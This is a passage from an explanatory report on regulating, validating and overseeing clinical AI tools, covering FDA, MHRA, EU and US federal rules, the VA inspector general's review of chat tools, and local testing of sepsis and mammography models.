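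Radiology tools generally fail the first test because they analyse images. A program that reads a typed history and suggests diagnoses to a doctor may pass all four tests and so reach the hospital without FDA review. The 2026 guidance is also more lenient than the 2022 version towards software that offers a single recommendation. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software passes the other tests.

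The fourth test for exemption from FDA review assumes that clinicians who can see the basis for a recommendation will judge it well. The CORA experiment gives reason to doubt this, because physicians often gave up a correct answer when a cited passage seemed to support a wrong one. Exemption is therefore poor evidence that a tool is low-risk.

Under Great Britain's Medical Devices Regulations 2002, whether software counts as a medical device also depends on its purpose, which the regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), infers from the maker's label, instructions and advertising. The MHRA considers a general-purpose LLM unlikely to be a device if its developer makes no medical claims for it. Makers can certify their own devices in class I, the lowest class, but devices in higher classes need approval from an outside body. Because the British rules derive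 from older European directives, they leave some diagnostic software in class I that current EU law would place in a higher class.

The NHS adds rules on how an organisation uses a system. Under the clinical safety standard DCB0160, an English NHS organisation that deploys health software must identify the hazards in its own setting, keep a log of them and have a trained clinician take responsibility for the safety case. NHS England's 2025 guidance on ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the note, distinguishes software that only transcribes, which is probably not a medical device, from software that summarises with generative AI, which probably is.

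### What the EU requires of an overseer

Diagnostic software generally needs an outside body's approval under EU medical device rules, and this requirement makes it high-risk under the EU's AI Act. The Act also has a separate list of high-risk systems, which includes those that triage emergency patients.

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, an organisation that changes the intended purpose of an AI system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk takes on the legal duties of its provider. A hospital that officially adopted an ordinary chatbot to suggest diagnoses could therefore have a manufacturer's obligations. The legal consequences are less clear when individual doctors do the same without telling anyone.

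Article 14 concerns the human check itself. Providers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, do the following:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
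- intervene in its operation or stop it.

Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties do not yet apply to diagnostic devices. They were due to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2, 2027, but in 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone that date to August 2, 2028. For emergency triage and the other separately listed uses, the date moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027.

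Article 14 covers three of the five conditions for meaningful oversight fairly well, namely information, skill and authority. It sets no minimum for the time spent on each case or the share of errors overseers must catch. In the Pakistani trial, planted errors lowered even the trained physicians' scores, so awareness of automation bias may achieve little by itself.

### The US federal test: what rests on the output

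Hospitals run by the US government must also follow *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) usually called M-25-21. It gave federal agencies a year to put safeguards on what it calls high-impact AI.

Vought defines AI as high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects people's rights, health or safety. Agencies must presume that AI meets this definition when it is used for the medical functions of devices or for patient diagnosis, risk assessment or treatment. An official who thinks a tool in these categories does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary.

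The phrase "a principal basis" is open to interpretation. AI can contribute to a diagnosis without being high-impact if the decision does not mainly depend on it. However, an agency cannot exclude a tool from the high-impact category just because a clinician reviews its output, since a tool can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

High-impact tools need seven minimum practices:

1. Testing before deployment that reflects expected real-world results.
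2. A written impact assessment, with comments from a reviewer who did not help develop the tool and a signature from the person accepting the risk.
3. Monitoring for falling performance and harmful effects.
4. Periodic training and assessment of the people who use the tool, specific to that tool.
5. Human oversight suited to the use and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm.
6. A timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate, for people whom an AI-enabled decision affects.
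7. A way for users and the public to give feedback, where appropriate.

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document these practices, and they must safely stop using any high-impact tool that does not comply. Pilots are exempt if they are small and short, the chief AI officer certifies them, patients can opt out where possible, and the agency applies the safeguards where practicable. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice that would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations, but must renew the waiver every year.

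The fifth practice is the most relevant to judging a clinician's review, but it is also the least specific, and the compliance reporting form does not make it more precise. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists the questions that agencies must answer about deployed high-impact tools. Most are multiple choice, such as whether the agency has tested the tool, whether it trains operators, and whether there is a fail-safe. None of them covers how often reviewers catch a wrong output, so an agency could give a satisfactory answer to every question even if its clinicians approved everything.

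### What the Veterans Health Administration runs

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has to publish its answers each year in an inventory of AI uses. Its healthcare arm, the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), is one of the largest public hospital systems in the world, so the inventory gives an unusually broad view of how one public provider classifies its tools. The 2025 edition, released in January 2026, lists 367 uses. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, 138 were deployed, 21 were pilots, 136 were still being developed or purchased, and 72 were retired. Of the 159 deployed or pilot uses, 107 were in health and medicine.

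One of the diagnostic tools marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. According to VA figures reported by MeriTalk, the odds of finding an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, are 21% higher with the device, an absolute gain of about 4 percentage points. These figures measure the doctor and device together, so they do not show how well doctors dismiss false marks or find polyps the software misses.

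Other tools estimate risk from patients' records. STORM identifies patients at high risk of overdose or suicide, and REACH VET identifies the 0.1% of veterans at highest risk of suicide so that clinicians can contact them. AuntMinnie's *Riverain secures VHA contract for ClearRead CT* reports a contract for software that looks for nodules on lung scans. The manufacturer reports that the software reduces missed nodules by 29%. A speaker at a hearing in the U.S. House of Representatives said VA uses AI for tasks ranging from analyzing medical images to creating summary diagnostic reports.

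VA classed 215 of the 367 uses as high-impact and 152 as not, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says*. It put none in a third category, for uses that an agency presumes to be high-impact but then finds are not. This implies that VA gave the high-impact label to every tool it recognised as falling under the healthcare presumption. A device that marks polyps during a live examination plainly falls under that presumption. Air Force Times reports that VA also gave the label to a chatbot, the one on its public website, VA.gov.

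Some clinical uses of AI may not be visible in the published inventory, however. OMB lets agencies report some common uses collectively, including drafting documents and summarising long reports. Agencies must list a high-impact use separately, but only once someone has judged it to be high-impact. A doctor who asks a general chat tool to draft a clinic note is doing something that closely resembles the office work on OMB's list, and a reader of the inventory could not tell the two apart. *Key AI Practices Could Help Address Challenges* (2025), testimony from GAO, Congress's audit agency, also recorded that VA had not yet carried out a recommendation to update the inventory.

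### A scribe with safeguards and two chat tools without

In October 2025, VA's Office of Inspector General (OIG), the department's internal watchdog, began examining how VHA clinicians were using chat tools. It considered the risk serious enough to publish a warning, *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on January 15, before it had finished the review. It published its full findings on June 11 in *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026).

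VA allowed staff to put patient information into two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT, which the department had built itself, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. According to MeriTalk, the inventory presented VA GPT as a help with administrative tasks, and more than 95,000 people had signed up. Clinicians could paste in a record or transcript, add an instruction, and copy the result into the patient's electronic record. At the time, neither tool could search the web, so they lacked current medical information. VHA later reported that Copilot Chat could search the web.

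VHA was also piloting Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to a visit and drafts the note. The two products did much the same work, but VA treated them very differently.

| | Ambient AI Scribe | VA GPT and Copilot Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical use | Drafts notes from a visit it has listened to | Draft notes and summarise records that staff paste in |
| Availability | Pilot | All VA staff |
| VA's classification | High-impact | Not high-impact |
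| Safeguards | All seven minimum practices, including testing before deployment, monitoring and added human oversight | General training, tip sheets and prompt libraries that nobody vetted |

M-25-21 allows some pilots to be exempted from the minimum practices. VA still applied those practices to the scribe pilot, but applied none of them to the tools that any employee could open.

The evidence of clinical use came from an application that two VHA employees had created for colleagues to share prompts. VA OIG found 135 prompts there and judged 79 to be clinical. Of those, 56 produced clinical notes, 17 summarised information and 6 did something else. Because staff had chosen to upload these prompts, the counts do not show what share of all chat use was clinical, and VA had no way of measuring it.

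Most of these prompts, 73 of the 79, were for drafting or summarising notes. The inspectors did not find that doctors were routinely asking a chatbot for a diagnosis, and they did not measure patient harm. They interviewed leaders, read policies and internal messages, and searched incident reports, but did not compare AI-written notes with what had happened to the patients.

Errors in notes can still lead to misdiagnosis, because other clinicians rely on the notes. The inspectors cite a study of AI-written clinical notes by Asgari and colleagues, in which 1.5% of sentences contained invented information. Of these inventions, 44% were major, meaning they could have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. That is about one major invention for every five notes of 30 sentences. The study also found that 3.5% of relevant sentences were missing from the output, and 17% of those omissions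 were major. Omissions are especially hard for a reviewer to spot in a fluent draft, and impossible for a clinician who later reads only the note. Nobody measured the equivalent rates for VA GPT or Copilot Chat, and they could have been higher or lower, since error rates depend heavily on the wording of the prompt.

### What VA could not see

The VA could not identify which notes AI had helped write. If a prompt had turned out to omit drug allergies from summaries, the hospitals could not have found the affected patients by searching for notes written with it. They also could not compare error rates between AI-assisted notes and other notes, or work out which prompts were safer.

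The two small teams that led VA's work on healthcare AI did not coordinate with VHA's National Center for Patient Safety when they made the chat tools available for clinical use. The teams were the National AI Institute within VHA, which had three staff, and the chief AI officer's team in the technology office. They worked together informally. The center's lead on AI told the inspectors that there had been a single meeting about AI with VHA's Digital Health Office and that attempts at contact had never led to a joint working group.

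Local staff could develop or buy AI without formal approval. This is hard to reconcile with the *Department of Veterans Affairs Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (2025), which describes changing the department's existing approval processes so that AI projects would pass through the inventory and governance process. M-25-21 has since replaced M-24-10. However, using a tool that the department has already approved for everyone is not a new project and might never have triggered such a process.

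The inspectors then searched VHA's incident reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year of medical errors and near misses, and found no mention of AI. This is weak evidence of safety because the system had no category for AI, and the center's AI lead explained that a safety manager might classify an incident by what happened to the patient without recognising that a chat tool had played a part. A missed allergy, for example, would then be recorded as a medication error. The center had asked in 2025 for AI to be added to the list of causes, but the Defense Health Agency, which shares the system, had made no formal decision.

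### The leaders' reasons and the inspectors' reply

The VA's AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and said users were responsible for how they used the results. The comparison is partly fair. Doctors often look things up online, and hospitals expect them to judge the results without testing each search beforehand.

The Department of Veterans Affairs Office of Inspector General rejected the comparison between chat tools and search engines because a search engine finds pages other people have written, whereas a chat tool composes new text, such as a note for a patient's record. A doctor can judge a web page partly by who published it, but has to check a summary against the record, which takes much of the time the summary was meant to save.

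Leaders also wanted staff to have the tools quickly and thought some safeguards impractical. One said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". Government policy did lean toward this approach. M-25-21 orders agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucracy, and VA's AI strategy, *Building the Future* (2025), lists wider employee access to AI tools first among its priorities. But while Vought also wanted decisions about risk taken at the lowest appropriate level, the memorandum assigns them to trained and accountable officials, and it is not clear that a nurse or doctor using a chat tool qualifies.

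The inspectors replied that the same memorandum requires safeguards in proportion to risk. They quote it as referring to the risks from AI's "use", but the official text reads "intended use". The official wording helps the leaders, who could argue that nobody intended the chat tools for clinical work. One leader told the inspectors that the tools "are not purpose-built as clinical solutions".

Little in the rest of the memorandum supports this argument. It defines high-impact AI by the role the output plays in a decision, applies the healthcare presumption to a tool's "use or expected use", and lists inappropriate repurposing among the sources of risk. VA also had good reason to expect clinical use, since it had authorised the tools for patient information and was running training sessions on using them in healthcare.

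A better defence is that a draft note is not a principal basis for any decision, because a clinician reads and corrects it first. Nextgov/FCW's *VA's latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026) quotes a similar argument from VA's press secretary after the January warning, that clinicians use AI only for support and staff always make the decisions about care. The inspectors reasoned in much the same way about their own use of Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and documents, which they said was not high-impact because AI was not the principal basis for their decisions. But they also used prompts that colleagues had reviewed and evaluated, and they checked the output against the original material, neither of which VA required of its clinicians.

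The defence also doesn't explain why VA classed the scribe as high-impact. Clinicians are supposed to review the scribe's drafts too. When a chat tool writes the same kind of note, either that review is enough to make both tools low-risk or both need testing and monitoring as well. VA appears to have classified products by their intended use, and so it classified the same task in two different ways.

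The leaders' complaint about practicality deserves more weight. A scribe has one function to test, but a chat tool can do almost anything, and nobody can test every prompt that 95,000 people might type. A hospital can narrow the problem by classifying tasks. It could leave staff free to draft emails, approve a small set of tested prompts for notes and summaries, and forbid requests for a diagnosis until somebody has evaluated that use. VA OIG suggests something close to the approved prompts, an organised effort to refine prompts and test their error rates. Staff would lose some freedom to experiment, and a few will ignore the limits, which is another reason to label AI-written notes.

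### The recommendations and VA's response

VA OIG made three recommendations to the Under Secretary for Health, who runs VHA. The first was to review how staff use the chat tools, decide which clinical uses are allowed and who oversees them, and plan how to reduce the risks. The second was to evaluate whether the safeguards for high-impact tools such as the scribe should be adapted for the chat tools. The third was to build AI risks into existing patient safety programs and train staff to recognise and report AI-related incidents.

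The Under Secretary agreed with the second and third and agreed "in principle" with the first. VHA had announced an Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Workgroup in January, during the inspection, and the department gave it most of the work. The National AI Institute and the chief AI officer's team co-chair the group, which reports to VHA's information technology committee. It is to write guidance on performance tests before deployment, impact assessments, monitoring, training for particular uses, and penalties for misuse.

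This would bring the chat tools close to the scribe's safeguards. But the response does not state that VA will classify them as high-impact. The classification matters because VA must switch off a high-impact tool that lacks the minimum practices, unless the tool has a waiver or is an exempt pilot. Internal guidance carries no such consequence, and VA can revise it at any time.

Some changes came sooner. After the January warning, VA gave the National Center for Patient Safety a place on its AI Assessment Subcommittee, a separate body under the same technology committee. The center has since supplied safety information for the launch of new generative AI tools and is working to have an AI category added to the incident reporting system. It also plans to teach staff to consider AI as a possible cause when investigating incidents.

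VA OIG's web page for the report still showed all three recommendations as open in mid-June 2026. VA aims to complete them by April 2027, a year after the deadline for federal agencies to have safeguards on their high-impact AI.

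## Testing a tool on local patients before clinicians rely on it

VA tested its scribe before deployment but did not do the same for its chat tools. Even a device with regulatory approval needs a local test, because the maker measured its accuracy on other hospitals' patients. A tool can do much worse in an external validation (a test on patients from outside its development data) than its maker's figures suggest.

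### Why a tool can fail in another hospital

One reason to test a tool locally is that its results can vary with the equipment a hospital uses. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's mammography system on images from NHS screening services. The system flagged 6.3% of women whose images came from an older Hologic machine, but 10.9% of those imaged on a newer Hologic model.

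Patients also differ between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a widely used model that did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. Patients with cancer or several conditions often have abnormal test results for reasons other than sepsis, which may make sepsis harder to detect.

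Disease rates also differ between hospitals, and a tool's positive predictive value changes with them, as it did for the collapsed-lung tool. Suppose two hospitals each use a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on 1,000 patients.

| | Hospital where 10% have the disease | Hospital where 1% have it |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients flagged | 90 of 100 | 9 of 10 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 90 of 900 | 99 of 990 |
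| Positive predictive value | 50% | about 8% |

The second hospital gets eleven false alarms for every correct flag, while the first gets one.

The threshold can also be wrong for a new hospital. Most tools calculate a score for each patient and flag those who score above the threshold. A lower threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. The maker chooses a threshold that works on its own test data, but that threshold may flag far too many patients, or too few, at a hospital with different machines or patients.

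### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which sells software for electronic patient records, released a model in 2018 that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that, in a test there, the model flagged nearly one patient in five, and that clinicians would have to evaluate eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

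Other hospitals' results varied widely. A common measure of such models is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model scores a random patient with the disease higher than a random patient without it. Random guessing would achieve 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites external validations of the Epic model with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

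The dispute was partly about what counts as sepsis. One of the Michigan researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers thought were too imprecise to be useful to a hospital. The model also used antibiotics as an input, and a doctor who has ordered antibiotics usually suspects an infection already.

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model. It uses a different statistical method, and each hospital can fine-tune it on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

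The new version still needed a different threshold at each health system. Wong and colleagues calculated the threshold, on a scale from 0 to 100, that would catch 60% of sepsis cases. It was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so if Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more than 40% of its cases. When each system used its own threshold, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. All four systems had fine-tuned the model, so the study cannot show how much of the improvement came from fine-tuning.

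Epic now agrees that hospitals should test the model locally. A spokesperson quoted by the healthcare journalist Vaidya said this was consistent with the company's guidance to customers. But Epic counted more than 100 organisations still using the first version in August 2025.

Testing a tool is also harder once clinicians rely on it. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals needed the alerts. An alert can also prompt a doctor to order blood cultures and antibiotics. The study's definition of sepsis included those orders, so the alerts may have made the model look more accurate than it was.

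### Defining the use and testing on stored cases

A hospital should start by writing down which patients the tool is for, who will see its output, what they may do with it, and how the hospital will decide whether a patient really had the disease. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals, using three common definitions of sepsis. The same scores gave an AUC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 depending on the definition, and the number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832. A hospital that chose its definition after seeing these results could make the model look better than it is.

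The next step is to run the tool on stored local cases that have known outcomes and that the maker did not use to develop it. Kelly and colleagues, many of whom work for Google, did this for 115,973 women at five NHS breast screening services, most of them screened in 2015 and 2016. They compared the system with the first person who read each mammogram.

| | Google's system | First human reader |
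|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 54.1% | 43.7% |
| Specificity | 94.3% | 95.2% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 9.33 | 7.54 |
| Women flagged for recall | 6.5% | 5.5% |

The system found more cancers than the first reader but also raised more false alarms. Its specificity was within the five-point margin that the study's managers had agreed in advance to accept. It did especially well on women attending for the first time, who have no earlier images for comparison, flagging 7.1% of them compared with the first reader's 11.8%.

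Both sensitivities look low because Kelly and colleagues counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months of the mammogram, including interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds, and cancers found at the next screen three years later. When they counted only the cancers that the original screen detected, the system's sensitivity was 91.3%. Most of a hospital's stored cases with a known diagnosis are ones that its own clinicians caught, so a test on those cases will leave out the cancers that everyone missed unless the hospital follows patients up for long enough.

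The system flagged 25% of the interval cancers, which suggests it could lead to earlier diagnosis. However, it marked the precise lesion in only 58.1% of the cancers it flagged, so in the rest, someone checking its mark would have looked in the wrong place.

Human judgment can also be an unreliable standard for marking the tool's answers. Octopath, a tool that looks for dividing cells on tissue slides, took part in the second phase of the AI Airlock, a programme the MHRA has run since 2024 in which makers test products alongside the regulator. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), Octopath detected 32% more dividing cells than pathologists did, and molecular staining suggested that many of these detections were real. A test that treated the pathologists' count as the truth would have marked correct detections as errors.

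### How many cases a test needs

The number of cases depends on how precise the answer has to be. To estimate a percentage *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, a test needs about

1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *d*² patients.

Estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points takes 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.0025, or about 138 patients. They must all have the disease, because healthy patients provide no information about sensitivity. If 1% of patients have it, the hospital would need about 13,800 consecutive scans to find that many.

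A quicker way is to mix 138 known cases from the archive with a similar number of scans from healthy patients. This estimates both sensitivity and specificity from fewer than 300 scans. It does not give the positive predictive value, because about half of the patients in the test set are ill. The hospital has to calculate that figure using its own disease rate.

### Running the tool in shadow mode

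In shadow mode, the tool runs on live cases without showing its output to the treating clinicians. This can reveal problems that tests on stored cases can miss, such as new scans that never reach the tool or that differ from the old ones. The Royal College of Radiologists (2024) places this step after independent validation and before staff training.

Dutta and colleagues ran Epic's model this way on 198,494 hospital visits before deciding whether to use it. The model scored patients every 15 minutes and stored the results where no clinician could see them. At one possible threshold, it would have caught 82% of sepsis cases, and clinicians would have had to evaluate 8.7 patients for each case. It worked better in the emergency department, where the AUC for sepsis in the next eight hours was 0.90, than in intensive care, where it was 0.76. When the researchers used only scores from before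 a doctor had ordered a lactate test, an early sign that the doctor suspects sepsis, the AUC for the whole visit fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Some of the model's apparent accuracy may therefore have come from scores produced after clinicians already suspected sepsis.

Google's system had its own silent trial at 12 London screening sites between November 2023 and February 2024, covering 9,266 examinations. It was fast, with a median of 17.7 minutes from the examination to its result, compared with about two days for the first human reading. But Kelly and colleagues found several obstacles to using it in routine care:

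- The national screening software could not record the AI's results automatically, and it required a reason for every recall, which the system did not supply.
- Eight of the nine screening services they interviewed used paper to direct work between readers, and the AI could not read or update it.
- The system could not process some examinations, such as those of women with breast implants, so each site would still need a second human reader.
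- National rules required two human readers for every mammogram.

The AI Airlock also found a difference between offline tests and a shadow run of TORTUS, an ambient scribe. A safeguard meant to stop users from manipulating the tool into doing other tasks worked well offline but made no significant difference in the shadow run, because real clinicians weren't trying to manipulate it. Another safeguard, which removes invented content, worked in both. The MHRA concludes that makers can prepare for unusual attacks but miss the ordinary variety of clinical work.

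Shadow mode cannot show how clinicians will respond to the output, since they don't see it. A companion study of Google's system tested this by having human readers arbitrate the system's recalls.

### Setting the threshold

The most serious problem in the London trial was the threshold, which Kelly and colleagues had set using older images, mostly from 2016. After about two weeks, they found the system was flagging 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers were recalling 3.8% and 5.3%. About eight in every 1,000 women at the second service had a cancer that screening detected, but the system flagged 123. In routine use, many of the false flags would have gone to arbitration and taken up the time the AI was supposed to save.

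The system could still tell cancers from healthy tissue as well as before. Its AUC, calculated for each breast, was 0.98 in both the old and the new images, so a hospital that checked only the AUC would have missed the problem. The system's scores had shifted relative to the threshold, probably because clinics had newer machines and different patients. Kelly and colleagues also found that human readers had become more selective since 2016, so the rate the system was compared with had changed too.

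The system was meant to flag at most two percentage points more women than the first reader, and to keep predicted arbitrations below 2.5 times the usual number. After Kelly and colleagues raised the threshold, the system flagged 6.7% of women at the first service, where the first reader recalled 4.7%. At the second service it still flagged 10%, over five points more than the human reader, so even a threshold based on recent local data did not fully solve the problem.

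They used the share of women flagged because nobody yet knew which women had cancer. That share is a useful early warning but a poor way to choose the final threshold, because raising the threshold always lowers the number of flags and may also cause the tool to miss cancers. Once outcomes are available, the hospital should check how many cancers it would miss at each threshold and how many false alarms its staff have time to review. It should then test its chosen threshold on cases not used to choose it, as Kelly and colleagues did in the stored-case study.

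### Checking subgroups

A tool can perform well on average but poorly for some patients. Kelly and colleagues looked for differences by age, ethnicity, deprivation and breast density, and found no consistent pattern of harm. For two groups, they could not rule out that the system's sensitivity was more than five points below the first reader's. One was women from the most deprived tenth of neighbourhoods. The system found more of their cancers than the first reader did, but the uncertainty ranged from 10 points worse to 24 points better. The other was women of mixed ethnicity, of whom only 21 had cancer. The system found one fewer of their cancers than the first reader did, which lowered its sensitivity by 4.8 points.

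These results are too imprecise to show whether the system is fair to those women. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a firm answer would take 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group, or roughly 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. That may be too few examinations, because the London trial found 73 cancers in 9,266, and at that rate it would take about 19,000 to reach 150 cancers.

Kelly and colleagues also excluded most women without a later screen from the stored-case study, because they could not confirm that these women were free of cancer. They acknowledge that this may have removed women who find it hard to attend. A hospital that tests its own tool should count the patients it leaves out, and should compare results by scanner and department as well as by personal characteristics. In the London clinics, the scanner model mattered more than any demographic difference the study could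 detect.

### Writing the safety case and hazard log

English NHS bodies record this work under a standard called DCB0160. A companion standard, DCB0129, applies to the tool's maker. The clinician responsible is called the clinical safety officer. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, the officer may hold workshops to identify hazards, judge the evidence that the hospital has reduced each risk, and review the hazard log and the safety case report, which sets out the argument that the product is safe enough for its intended use.

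The hospital should begin the hazard log before testing, because the log determines what the tests need to show. These example entries for a mammography tool are based on problems in the London trial.

| Hazard | Possible harm | Control | Evidence that the control works |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new scanner changes the tool's scores | Needless recalls or missed cancers | Check the threshold before using the tool with that scanner | Share of women flagged, by scanner, in shadow mode |
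| The tool cannot process an examination | Only one person reads the mammogram | Send it to a second human reader | Trial run with implants and missing images |
| A result does not reach the patient's record | A woman with cancer is not called back | Compare the tool's results with the records every day | Number of mismatches in shadow mode |

Many hazard logs will also list a clinician's review as a control, and that review needs evidence like any other control. In the CORA experiment, physicians abandoned about a third of their right answers when the AI contradicted them. The MHRA warns against treating human oversight as a fixed safety control, because people may check less carefully as they come to trust a product. Its *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) describes a possible case from a test of chest X-ray software, in which readers in Glasgow agreed with the AI more often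 as time went on, while agreement in Leeds stayed fairly stable. The Glasgow readers were all trainees and some worked at night, whereas three of the four in Leeds had more than ten years' experience and all worked during the day. With only four readers at each site, one person could account for the difference.

The standards require a process but do not set a minimum accuracy, so the hospital has to decide in advance what result would be good enough. NHS England calls the standards mandatory, but according to its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, health bodies currently have only a duty to "have regard to" them. Parliament has since created a power to require compliance, and future versions of the standards are likely to use it. The current versions date from 2018. In focus groups that NHS England held in 2025, participants said these versions lacked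 rules on AI and sufficient means of checking compliance. A public consultation on revising them closed in September 2026.

### Deciding who may stop the tool

Before launch, the hospital has to decide who can switch the tool off and for what reasons. One NHS trust described by the NHS AI and Digital Regulations Service had a group of clinical and technical staff who met monthly to oversee all its AI projects. Such a group can approve a tool, but it meets too rarely to deal with urgent faults. The senior clinician on duty should be able to stop the tool immediately, and the group can then decide when to restart it.

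Clinicians will be more willing to switch the tool off if the hospital has agreed beforehand on the reasons for doing so. These could include a sudden rise in the share of patients flagged, a result attached to the wrong patient, or a new scanner that nobody has tested. The same list can guide the checks after launch. The hospital also needs a way to work without the tool, and should practise it. A screening service that has given up its second readers may be unable to switch the tool off even when it knows something is wrong.

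Staff should be able to find out which version of the tool is running and who is responsible for it. The NSW Agency for Clinical Innovation's *AI system implementation issues and risk mitigation*, a guide for public hospitals in New South Wales, recommends keeping a register of this information and the results of local tests. The guide cautions that many of its recommendations come from experts and have not been tried in real health systems.

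### What a small hospital can do

A small hospital may never see enough cases to test a tool properly. If it performs 3,000 relevant scans a year and 1% of patients have the disease, it will see 30 cases a year and need more than four years to reach 138. Even if the tool detected all 30 cases in the first year, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 88%.

Ten such hospitals would reach 138 cases in about six months if they tested the tool together, and they would not have to share patient records. In the study of Epic's second version, each health system analysed its own data, and Wong and colleagues pooled only the results. In the Mass General Brigham trial, the two smallest hospitals had just 102 of the group's 5,832 sepsis cases, on the broadest definition. The model's AUC was 0.89 both at those two hospitals and across the whole group, and the larger total made the small hospitals'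 result easier to trust.

But pooling can hide differences between hospitals. In the AI Airlock pilot, chest X-rays from Glasgow had twice as many image artefacts as those from Leeds. The Glasgow X-rays also formed four clusters, probably because they came from four hospitals. The MHRA warns that a national test set may not replace local validation. Hospitals in a region can therefore share the work of estimating sensitivity and checking subgroups, but each still has to test its own scanners, computer connections and threshold.

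That local test can be much smaller. To measure a flag rate of about 10% to within three percentage points, a hospital needs around 385 consecutive scans, and it does not have to know which patients are ill. A test of that size at each London service would probably have shown that the threshold was wrong. It would not show how many cancers the tool misses, so the hospital still needs the regional result.

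The Royal College of Radiologists' *AI deployment fundamentals for medical imaging* (2024) is addressed to imaging networks as well as individual trusts, and regional networks chose the tools in the NHS chest-scan programme. A network could make its contract conditional on a pooled test, so that small hospitals would not have to accept a tool untested on patients like their own. A hospital outside any network can ask the maker for results from places with similar scanners and patients. If there are none, it would be safer to use the tool only where a clinician will read every scan anyway.

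## Choosing where the human sits in the workflow

AI saves staff time only if the hospital gives up some human reading, and which reading it gives up determines which of the AI's mistakes a person can still catch.

The best evidence on this choice comes from breast screening. Kelly and colleagues note that screening programmes outside the United States have two people read each mammogram. These programmes can therefore replace one reader with software and still have a person look at every image. They also learn within a few years which women had cancer. Researchers have tried AI in five positions in the workflow.

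| Position of the AI | If the AI finds nothing suspicious | If the AI flags the scan |
|---|---|---|
| Marker: highlights suspicious areas for the usual readers | Two people read it and see no marks | Two people read it and see the marks |
| Sorter: scores each scan before anyone reads it | One person reads it | Two people read it |
| Second reader: replaces one of the two people | One person reads it | One person reads it, and arbiters settle any disagreement |
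| Extra reader: checks scans that two people have cleared | The two people's decision stands | Senior readers look again |
| Sole reader of low-risk scans | Nobody reads it | One or two people read it |

In all five arrangements, people review the AI's flags before recalling a woman for more tests, so they can stop a false alarm. The arrangements differ more in who could catch a cancer the AI misses. If the AI marks scans or acts as an extra reader, two people could still find the cancer. If it sorts scans or replaces the second reader, only one person could, and that person may know that the AI flagged nothing. If the AI clears low-risk scans by itself, nobody looks again until the woman has symptoms or attends her next screen.

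Marking changes the workflow least, but it doesn't reduce the number of readings. In *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, readers with AI support found 9.0 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.8 without it, and the recall rate rose from 5.4% to 6.1%. The gain in detection is about three times that in early results from a large Swedish randomised trial, so other differences between the two groups of women may explain part of it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that researchers advise AI makers to focus on reducing missed cancers, because readers may dismiss a false mark. When the AI misses a cancer, there is no mark to prompt the reader to check its judgement.

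### The Swedish trial of AI as a sorter

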